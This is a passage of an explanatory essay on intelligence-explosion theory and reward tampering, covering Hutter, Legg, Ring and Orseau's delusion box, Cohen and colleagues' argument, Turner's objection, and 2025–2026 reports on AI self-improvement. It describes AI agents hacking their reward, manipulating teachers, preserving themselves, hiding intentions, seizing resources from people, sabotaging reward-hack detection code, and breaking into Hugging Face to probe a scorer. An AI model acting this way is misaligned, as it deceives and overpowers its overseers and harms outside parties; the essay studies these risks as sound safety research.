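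An outward explosion is much more dangerous. Outsiders would have to compete with superior minds for resources, and Hutter thinks they could probably only flee. The speed of light is the only theoretical limit on how fast the computers could expand, and once they expanded fast enough, escape would become impossible. He writes that this would end the outsiders' existence or convert it, presumably into a virtual one.

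He doesn't predict whether inward or outward expansion would dominate. Technology currently grows in both directions, as computers become faster and more numerous. He notes that people increasingly explore virtual worlds, which they can design as they like, while expanding further outward now means going into the deep sea or space, which is very expensive. This may explain why people have turned inward, but it doesn't show that the insiders would, since expansion into space or across a desert may be much cheaper for machines.

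The economist Robin Hanson, who had also replied to Chalmers, thought Hutter's reply was the best of the others. In his blog post *Hutter on Singularity*, he disputes the idea of a point at which understanding becomes impossible. Foragers found farming societies increasingly hard to understand, as farmers did industrial cities, but neither group reached a sharp boundary. He also doubts that the newcomers would quickly take all the land. Farmers did quickly displace foragers from land they could use, but industry has left most farmland alone through many doublings of the industrial economy. If land isn't central to the new economy, old ways of using it might continue for a great many doublings.

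This is reassuring when measured in doublings, but less so in years, because doublings may become much faster. Hutter cites Hanson's own estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and that a machine economy might double every month or even every week. Fifty doublings would take 750 years at the industrial rate but less than a year at the weekly one. A reader of Hanson's post calculated that if the number of AIs doubled every year, they would outnumber people by about 100,000 to one within 50 years of the first AI. The reader also thought that machines would need land after all, to generate electricity and get rid of heat.

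*Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), Hanson's reply in the journal, treats the conflict between people and machines as similar in kind to ordinary conflicts between generations. According to Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Hanson wanted to handle it with familiar arrangements such as contracts, in which the older generation pays the younger to keep certain loyalties. Parents can rely on such arrangements partly because their children are not vastly more capable than they are. Chalmers answered that people might have too little to offer much more powerful minds, which might also have little reason to respect human law.

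### Competition and the value of a life

Hutter's most important claim for AI safety is that competition would eventually leave the virtual world populated mostly by minds whose goal is to acquire resources. People could choose the goals of the first artificial minds, but he writes that "ultimately we will lose control", because those minds would build others. If many independent minds compete for limited computing power, those that want more of it will tend to get more and make more copies of themselves, while the others die out. The resource-seeking minds will be hostile whenever hostility benefits them. Hutter doesn't think this has to mean war, because economic competition has often replaced war where war makes both sides worse off. He expects a world that is neither heaven nor hell for its inhabitants.

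Selection can produce this outcome even if no designer makes a mistake and no mind seeks power at the start. Chalmers was more hopeful that the original goals would last. He thought an AI that valued scientific progress would naturally build successors that valued it too. If software minds can copy their goals exactly, random changes will be rare, and selection will have less variation to act on. But rival companies and governments may build minds with different goals from the beginning. Exact copying would then help resource-seeking minds spread.

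Hutter says this could be avoided if one mind ran the whole virtual world or a powerful government controlled it. Such a world might be peaceful, but he thinks it could require people to give up their privacy and much of their freedom. His analysis covers only worlds shaped by competition, so his prediction about goals applies only where no such authority exists.

Hutter also expects virtual life to become cheap and very diverse well before any explosion, because copying a virtual person would take little more than the memory and computing power needed to run the copy. He thinks people value life partly because it is expensive to produce and replace, and that they would value it less if it became cheap. Someone with a backup from yesterday might take part in a deadly game, since dying would lose them only one day. Governments would stop paying Hutter's own salary if a digital copy of him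 could do the same research for almost nothing. He adds that it may become ethically acceptable to freeze, alter or kill AIs at will, and that laws against experiments on them may never appear.

This is a plausible prediction of how people would behave, but it doesn't make the behaviour acceptable, because suffering is no less bad for a mind that is easy to replace. Hutter's own view of consciousness makes the problem worse, since it implies that the easily replaced minds in his virtual world are people. He writes in his "Personal Remarks" that he believes any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether it runs on neurons or silicon, and that a person's identity and consciousness would survive a transfer to a computer.

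The same section explains why the paper seems so calm about the possible end of humanity. Hutter considered which futures were plausible and deliberately set aside which were desirable. He was unsure how much choice people have and whether anyone can beat evolutionary forces. He also asked who "we" are when people talk about what we want. He mentioned diversity, friendly AI and the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe as possible universal values. A future without humans could satisfy the last of these. He raised that value only as a question, but it helps to explain why he could describe the outsiders' end without calling it a catastrophe. Legg, by contrast, treated human extinction as the outcome to prevent.

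Hutter thought that if anything stopped a singularity, it would most likely be a decision not to build the necessary machines. He didn't think such a decision was very likely, and he compared the political difficulty to that of acting on climate change.

### Could anyone tell?

Hutter asks in what sense intelligence has exploded if insiders feel no change and outsiders see only noise. He compares this to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. But an event can happen without witnesses, and this one would leave evidence. Although the insiders wouldn't notice a uniform speed-up, they could test whether they had become more intelligent by saving a copy of one of their minds and running it ten years later, at the new speed, against its successors. The old mind would do as well as the new ones if only speed had changed, but would lose if intelligence had grown.

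Outsiders could run a test too, as long as the insiders were willing to answer questions. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. For example, a person can multiply two large primes to check their product, even if a machine took the equivalent of centuries to find them. The outsiders might not learn whether the machine was more intelligent or merely faster, but they would know that it could do things they couldn't.

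In his 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers was also more inclined than Hutter to think that people would notice an intelligence explosion. He thought even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside the virtual world. An outward one might give outsiders a brief period of contact or kill them suddenly, although he agreed that they were unlikely to observe the whole process. Insiders would probably have some unaccelerated processes to compare themselves with, and they could recognise the difference that better algorithms made.

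Chalmers agreed that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a group of equally gifted minds running 158 million times as fast could do this. Chalmers thought such a being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and then choosing which to call an increase in intelligence. The choice makes little difference to the outsiders' safety, because a rival with the same abilities and a thousand times as much time to think is dangerous either way.

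A uniform speed-up is also physically difficult. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth. At 1,000 times normal speed, insiders on opposite sides of the planet would wait over a minute for a message that once seemed instant. To avoid noticing the delay, they would have to keep the whole computer in a small space. Their power stations, chip factories and laboratory experiments would still run at normal speed.

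This weakens Solomonoff's law as well. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post, Yudkowsky asks how fast engineers at the chipmaker Intel would improve their chips if they had only old computers, or had computers from ten years in the future. He rejects the idea that their progress would keep pace with the speed of their machines. Unlike AIs, these engineers think at human speed, but AIs would also have to wait for factories. If each new generation of chips takes three months to manufacture, however fast its designers think, the first ten doublings take about six and a half years instead of four, and each later one takes at least three months. Speed would still grow about sixteenfold each year, an extraordinary change for the outsiders, but it would never become infinite in a finite time.

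Even then, faster research leads to more intelligent machines only if the research keeps producing results. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. Hutter had at least examined whether intelligence has a maximum, which is one way the thesis could fail.

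## Does an upper limit on intelligence rule out an explosion?

Universal intelligence, written Υ, is an agent's average reward over all computable environments. It runs from 0 to 1, and no agent can score higher than AIXI. If Υ is the right measure, intelligence has an upper limit. Hutter writes that, at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

An upper limit on intelligence rules out infinite intelligence, which Hutter calls an intelligence singularity. He uses "intelligence explosion" for the weaker idea of a rapid rise to far beyond the human level, which a limit prevents only if people are already close to that limit. He therefore looks at how agents approach a limit, starting with games in which nobody disputes what it means to play well.

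### Noughts and crosses, and chess

In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, no agent could behave more intelligently than one that played perfectly. Programs easily learn to play perfectly by playing against themselves. Once they do, faster computers would let them play more games per second without playing any better.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. No practical computer can do this, so players can keep getting closer to the limit without reaching it. (Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.) No computer can run AIXI, so real agents can likewise keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

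Hutter then imagines a chess program whose intelligence I equals the time t, on a scale where perfect play is 1. The program reaches 1 at time 1 without an explosion. Measuring the same program by 1/(1 − I) gives a score of 10 when I is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. This score goes to infinity as t approaches 1, although the change of scale doesn't affect how the program plays. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to I makes a program only slightly more intelligent, whatever its starting level.

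This is only an intuition, and the other scale can be just as natural. Suppose I is the share of moves a player gets right. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of moves it takes to make a mistake. A player who gets 99% of moves right gets through 40 moves without a mistake 67% of the time, while one who gets 99.9% right does so 96% of the time. Against an opponent who punishes every mistake, that lead of 0.009 would decide many games. Hutter similarly suggests that in a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny lead on Υ might determine which of them survives, gains power or transforms the universe. He compares this to races won by a split second, though he admits the analogy is weak.

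The way Υ weights environments makes small differences even harder to interpret. If the real world took 1,000 bits to describe, an agent that went from useless to perfect there, and stayed the same everywhere else, would raise its score by at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). An agent that is helpless in the real world and one that is extremely powerful there could therefore have almost the same Υ score.

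### How far below the limit are people?

If people are far below the upper limit on intelligence, outsiders could in effect experience an intelligence explosion long before any machine came near that limit. If people are already close to it, machines with enormous computing power but humanlike ways of sensing and acting would be more intelligent than people without being incomprehensible. Hutter doubts that people are nearly optimal at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out, because behaviour that once looked irrational often makes sense when one knows the person's goal.

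His doubts come from comparing species. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and the difference isn't just speed. He sees no good argument that people are near the limit of what biology allows, and even less reason to think they are near the limit of what software allows. Chalmers had answered this obstacle in much the same way in his 2010 article, arguing that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to that limit.

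People studied chess for centuries, and programs now easily beat the best players, so the best human play was well below the limit. But people are much closer to the limit in some other tasks. In Legg and Hutter's game with two fair coins, even AIXI can't do better than always guessing one head. How far a machine could surpass people at a task probably depends on how much thinking helps and how much the outcome depends on information that nobody has.

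Hutter concludes that machines could plausibly be much more intelligent than people, but he leaves open whether the arrival of such machines would count as an explosion. Even if machines have room to improve, they may not be able to do so quickly.

### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Legg proved a different kind of limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), where he asks how close a program that a computer can run could come to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. The program reads the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next digit. Legg allows the program unlimited time, memory and data, and counts the sequence as learned if the program eventually stops making mistakes.

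Even so, every predictor fails on some sequence. One can build such a sequence by always writing the digit that the predictor doesn't guess. The program that generates it is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse each answer. A predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity up to n bits must therefore have complexity of at least about n bits itself. Legg also showed that such predictors exist for every n and need not be much more complex than n bits.

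He then showed that beyond some value of n, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program is one of these predictors. He puts this value at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and computer. Suppose there were a proof for n = 1,000,000. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. It would need a fixed number of bits for the axioms and the search, plus a few dozen to specify n. But the predictor has a complexity of about a million bits, so no short program can print it, and the proof can't exist.

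A machine would get stuck if it refused to replace itself until it had proved that its successor was a very general predictor, but it would avoid this by testing its successors instead. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. His theorem means that neither people nor machines could always prove in advance how general the next generation's abilities would be, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

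The complexity result also implies that a machine that improved itself without any new data could not keep rising on Legg's scale, because a program can't print something much more complex than itself and its input. This is a weak restriction in practice, since 1,000 bits is about two lines of text and AI models learn from enormous amounts of outside data.

The problematic sequences are also extremely hard to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that can learn any sequence whose nth digit eventually takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the 300th digit, this allows about 10^90 steps. A machine will probably never need to predict anything harder, although this predictor would be far too slow to use. Legg extends his results to reinforcement learners, because they have to predict their rewards, but the same qualification applies. His theorems don't address how quickly a machine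 with limited computing power can find better methods.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) addresses that question by looking at the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is what an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He proposes writing down possible curves for this return and testing them against history, including the evolution of the human brain, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs. On this approach, an upper limit matters only if machines get close enough to it for returns to fall. An explosion can also fail far below the limit if each improvement makes the next one too much harder to find.

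Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that people can try to measure. Their basic quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A. If a company can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or chips, and find that it would do so if

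$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort, so their ratio measures how much progress a given increase in effort brings. The term ε_{R,C} measures how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, C, and ε_{C,A} measures how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

Hutter's problem with scales doesn't arise here. Halving the unit of capability halves the rise in research effort per unit but doubles the number of units gained from the same increase in efficiency, so the product stays the same. Replacing I with 1/(1 − I) therefore can't turn a fading process into an accelerating one, as long as acceleration refers to algorithmic efficiency.

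An upper limit on intelligence would show up as a fall in ε_{C,A}. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, with a hard ceiling on capability, efficiency could keep accelerating while models stopped improving. They see no sign of this yet. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, capability has risen by a nearly constant amount for each tenfold increase in computing power, over many orders of magnitude. This shows that AI has not come close to a ceiling on the abilities the index measures, but not how high that ceiling is.

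### What researchers had measured by late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the first factor 1, and they put ε_{C,A} at about 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index brings at least 15% more research effort, because 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

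Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they think the gain per point is probably increasing.

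On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues came to the same conclusion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, the returns stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

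If Cunningham's condition used these returns instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 15% to between 8% and 13%, and the estimate of 9% would no longer be clearly below it. The substitution is rough because Cunningham includes computing power for experiments in research effort, while the other estimates concern labour. Still, it shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the returns, which nobody knows well.

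Several things could hinder an explosion. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause one if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may improve only some parts of the process. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, cutting one step's use to almost nothing only about doubles the overall efficiency. Growth would then speed up only temporarily, even though intelligence is nowhere near its limit.

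Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% in March (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The company had not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the capability scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports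 that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though METR considered this share very uncertain. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A twelvefold gain over 16 points on the index would just about reach Cunningham's threshold, but the internal model is probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would be smaller. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had also warned about staff surveys because its own research had shown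 that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

These measurements are relevant to Yudkowsky's question about returns, but hardly at all to Hutter's question about limits. Even a doubled pace doesn't prove an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Progress can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much each improvement contributes to the next, which outsiders can't easily check at Anthropic. The company removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster.

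METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate how much the models have improved, because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to start in such tasks, including programming and mathematics, than in work that is harder to check. Hutter's measure, Υ, averages over all computable environments, so a machine could improve explosively at designing AI and its score could still rise only a little. Such a machine could still be dangerous, because software skills are enough to attack computer systems.

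## Why might a universal agent take control of its own reward?

A designer who trains an agent with rewards hopes that doing the task will always bring more reward than anything else the agent could do. A very capable agent might find something that brings more, such as taking control of whatever produces the reward. Hutter raised this possibility in his 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion. He expected competition in a virtual world to produce minds as close to AIXI as their computing power allowed, so he listed questions about AIXI's behaviour and guessed at the answers.

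Hutter asked whether AIXI would "take drugs", meaning hack its own reward system. He thought it probably wouldn't, because doing so would lead to an early death and little reward in the long run. But he thought it probably would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He also thought it would probably listen to its teachers and trust them, and that it might kill itself if its upbringing had convinced it that maximal reward awaited in heaven. He said most questions of this kind were still open.

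The argument that AIXI would refuse drugs depends on the drugs being harmful. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 cycles left and can earn a reward of 0.5 in each by doing its task, for a total of 500. A drug that gave it a reward of 1 for ten cycles and then killed it would bring only 10. A harmless hack that fixed its reward at 1 would bring 1,000. Because AIXI compares total rewards, it would refuse the drug but choose the harmless hack.

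### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau described such a hack in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* in 2011. Their "delusion box" stands for any means by which an agent can change its own sensory input. Each of the agent's actions includes both an ordinary action in the world and a program that the box uses to rewrite the world's response before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, and the agent's choice of program is hidden from the outside world.

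Ring and Orseau compare four variants of AIXI that differ in what they value:

- The reward-seeker values the reward it observes.
- The goal-seeker wants observations showing that it has reached a fixed goal, preferably soon.
- The prediction-seeker gets a point for every observation it predicts correctly.
- The knowledge-seeker wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

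The reward-seeker programs the box to show a constant reward of 1, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box and r̄ the average reward it would get without using it. Using the box then brings at least P per cycle, and not using it brings at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

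An agent whose reward averages 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one whose reward averages 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. The formula gives a cautious bound because it assumes that ordinary behaviour would earn the maximum reward if there were no box.

The goal-seeker can use the box to fake observations that it has reached its goal. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so even a small chance that the box exists can make it worth trying. If the goal takes 11 steps to reach and a single observation can fake it, a probability of about 0.1% is enough. The prediction-seeker uses the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly. Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

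*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a reply from the same year, points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments". This hardly matters for the reward-seeker, whose use of the box follows almost directly from its definition. Ring and Orseau had also suggested that the knowledge-seeker might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it was the only one of the four agents to behave as designed. *Model-based Utility Functions* objects that it is too specialised to help people who want agents for other purposes. Another concern is that an agent that wants to learn as much as possible might well learn a lot from experiments on people.

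In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau make the agent mortal by letting the environment read and change its program. A reward-seeker that has fixed its reward at 1 can then lose that reward only if something changes its program. In a simplified case, the program can change only into a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. Ring and Orseau argue that the best possible reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

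They compare this to drug use, except that the reward-seeker can still think clearly. It can also still see the world, because it needs to fake only the reward, not the rest of its observation. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, which blinds them to danger. A goal-seeker might therefore look for safety before using the box, for example by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. An agent that tampers with its reward thus has something to protect, and people who might interfere are an obvious threat to it.

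Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. They don't explain why a well-trained agent that had never tampered with its reward would start to consider doing so.

### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, explains why an agent might take control of its own reward. Cohen and Hutter retell the paper's main example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. In the example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

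The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so two world-models fit all its experience equally well. In one, reward is the number on the box, as the designers intended. In the other, reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is correct by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the paper, which rules out the world-model the designers wanted it to learn. From then on, it tries to control what the camera sees.

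Better rewards wouldn't prevent this, because any physical reward has to reach the agent through some channel. If every reward has come through that channel, the agent can't learn from those rewards that the channel doesn't matter. The problem arises even in the example, where the box evaluates the world perfectly and the operators never reward the wrong thing.

The paper needs six premises to turn this example into a general argument:

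1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on the result.
3. It is unlikely to start with a strong bias against the idea that reward is what the camera sees.
4. It can test the two ideas against each other cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
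6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The second, third and fourth premises depend on one another. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by doing its task and would earn 1 by controlling the camera, and that it must give up one step's reward to test this. If it thinks the camera idea has a 1% chance of being right and it has 1,000 steps left, it gives up 0.6 for an expected gain of about 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or 4. If it has only ten steps left, the expected gain is less than 0.04 and the test isn't worth it. An agent that considers only near-term reward therefore has much less reason to experiment, which is the idea behind the myopic designs Cohen and Hutter also worked on.

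A strong bias has a similar effect. If the camera idea needed a program 20 bits longer, the universal prior would give it about a millionth of the other idea's weight, and the test in this example would be worthwhile only with more than about 1.6 million steps left. Cohen accepts that such a bias is likely in an agent that has only seen chessboards, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much shorter description of its experience than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that stores the result. He expects the bias to be small in an agent that works in the real world, since that agent has to model physical objects anyway.

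### From tampering to taking power

An agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum can still try to keep it there. Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that more energy can always further reduce the risk to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The last two premises imply that a sufficiently advanced agent would win, leaving people with no energy to live on.

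This holds even if the agent gains very little from the extra protection, provided that trying to get it carries almost no risk. Suppose the camera has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing permanently each year, and the agent counts its reward over 100 years. It can expect about 95 years' worth. Perfect protection would raise this to 100, so trying to seize power would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything were below about 5%. The catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the sixth premise, because an agent only slightly more capable than people might prefer not to try. If the agent expected people to discover its tampering and switch it off, it would gain far more by disarming them, so it would accept a higher risk.

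An agent might also hide its intentions while it prepared to take control of its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls reward tampering "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes maximising reward seriously. It argues that the mere prospect of tampering later would give the agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now. Before a takeover, the agent might earn its ordinary rewards mainly to avoid suspicion. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence that the agent was safe, which also makes the theory hard to test by observation.

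After the 2022 paper, Cohen estimated that if people deploy human-level AI by 2070, there is at least a 39% chance that advanced AI would kill everyone. He deliberately chose optimistic numbers and added up the possible ways to survive as if they never overlapped, which makes the estimated chance of survival as high as possible. Of the six premises, he was most willing to doubt that agents would explore rationally, partly because he had designed a theoretical agent that doesn't.

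### Whether trained agents want reward

For AIXI, the first two premises hold almost by definition. The argument is much weaker for systems that people train, because it has to assume that such a system is trying to get reward. Cohen considers this assumption part of the first premise, but he has admitted that the wording doesn't make that clear. The argument depends most on this assumption, because an agent that isn't trying to get reward has no reward-based reason to put paper in front of the camera, however well it can predict what would happen.

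Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. In most current training, reward is a signal that strengthens whichever computations led to it. A robot that gets reward for picking up trash will develop the ability to recognise trash, a tendency to look for it and a habit of putting it away. It may end up wanting to tidy up without caring about the reward signal.

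A critic of Cohen's argument gave the example of a monk who believes narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because he knows they would change what he cares about. Similarly, an agent could understand that tampering would bring more reward and still not do it.

Cohen replied that an agent can't be very good at getting reward in unfamiliar situations without trying to get it. He imagined an agent that has to play one new video game after another, 50 times each. In its first attempts at a game, it has to find out what raises the score, and then do that. Once training has produced an agent with this strategy, Cohen expects it to use it elsewhere too. He thinks the agent will behave the same way whether it wants reward for its own sake or for some deeper reason.

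This is a good argument that a very general agent must be able to pursue a score, but it doesn't show which score the agent will pursue once it can tamper with the scoring. A person learning a new game also watches the score to find out what counts as success, and rarely wants to rewire the machine. As long as neither can tamper, an agent that wants to win and an agent that wants the number to go up will behave identically during training and get the same reward, so training can't select between them. The result depends on which motive the training process produces more easily. Nobody knows this for advanced systems, so Cohen's argument and Turner's both become uncertain at this point.

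People learn partly from reward, but most don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward circuits. The two sides also disagreed about what this shows. Cohen thought it showed only that people also have innate goals, such as sexual attraction, which many feel before any experience could have rewarded it. One of his readers replied that Turner's side already allowed for this, since their theory includes reward circuits that genes build into the brain.

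Turner's objection applies less well to some kinds of AI. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead and chooses moves that lead to a predicted win, so its training signal is close to being its target. AIXI works this way too. The more a future system chooses actions by planning towards predicted reward, the better the 2022 argument fits it.

Even agents that don't care about reward may want to control it. Quintin Pope, who has worked with Turner, suggested that an AI with other goals would probably still want control of the reward button, to stop people from using it to change those goals. He regarded this as seeking power, which almost any goal can encourage, rather than reward, though the difference might not matter much to the people who lose control of the button.

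### Reward hacking in language models

Language models are a difficult test of these ideas because reward is only part of their training. Wyeth and Hutter note that most of this training now consists of learning to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. A model rewarded for writing good summaries has the same two options as the agent with the camera. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes them as improving the summaries and manipulating the measurement of their quality. It calls the second option wireheading, after experiments that stimulated the brain's reward centres directly through wires.

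In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned reward hacking on the kind of programming tasks the company uses for real training. The researchers gave a model information about possible hacks, and it learned to get credit for tasks it hadn't solved. It also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

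The sabotage looks like an agent protecting its source of reward, as the theory predicts. But a pure reward-maximiser would have no reason to help criminals when this brought it no reward. The researchers also found that most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, even though it went on hacking. AIXI's behaviour towards people wouldn't depend on whether they approved of its hacks, unless their approval affected its future reward. These results fit Turner's account better, because they suggest that rewarding the hacks changed the model's general character, and that the change depended on what the hacking seemed to imply about the model.

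The events of July 2026 are closer to the example of the box. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

These agents harmed an outside organisation while trying to find out what determined their score, and an agent in the 2022 argument would also want to find out what determines its reward. This makes it harder to dismiss the first part of the argument as applying only to ideal machines. But the behaviour is weak evidence for the theory, because training that repeatedly rewards models for passing tests could also create a habit of studying how tests are scored, just as Turner's robot acquires a habit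 of looking for trash. The step to taking power requires an agent that wants to keep its reward at the maximum for as long as possible, and investigating a scorer is no evidence of that. Better evidence would be a system that abandoned the tasks it had learned to do well in order to secure a reward signal it had never been able to reach.

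## How can an agent be designed not to tamper with its reward?

Tom Everitt and his co-authors looked for agents that would gain nothing from tampering, even if they could do it. The obvious defence is to isolate or encrypt whatever produces the reward, but they expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most barriers of this kind.

A simpler problem to start with is one in which some of an agent's rewards are wrong and it doesn't know which. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state of the world a true reward, which the designers intend, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 while the true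 reward is 0. In a real experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and got a high score while losing every race. The model treats both cases as corruption, so it covers badly specified rewards as well as tampering.

### Why an agent needs some trustworthy feedback

Everitt and his co-authors measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows exactly which world it is in. Their first theorem is that if every combination of true and observed rewards is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

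The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. An agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards over 100 steps in each world add up to 100. Suppose the best possible total in each world is 100 and the worst is 0. An agent that earns 90 in one world then earns 10 in the other, where its regret is 90. Its worst-case regret is lowest, at 50, when it earns 50 in both.

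This mostly shows that designers have to assume something about where the errors are. Even if they know that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there, an ordinary reward-maximiser can fail because it goes wherever the observed reward is highest. An agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can fail just as badly under the same assumptions. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best, but that state could be corrupt and nearly worthless without changing anything the agent has observed. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can miss 0.99 of a possible true reward of 1 per step. These are worst cases, and an agent with good prior beliefs about likely errors could do much better on average.

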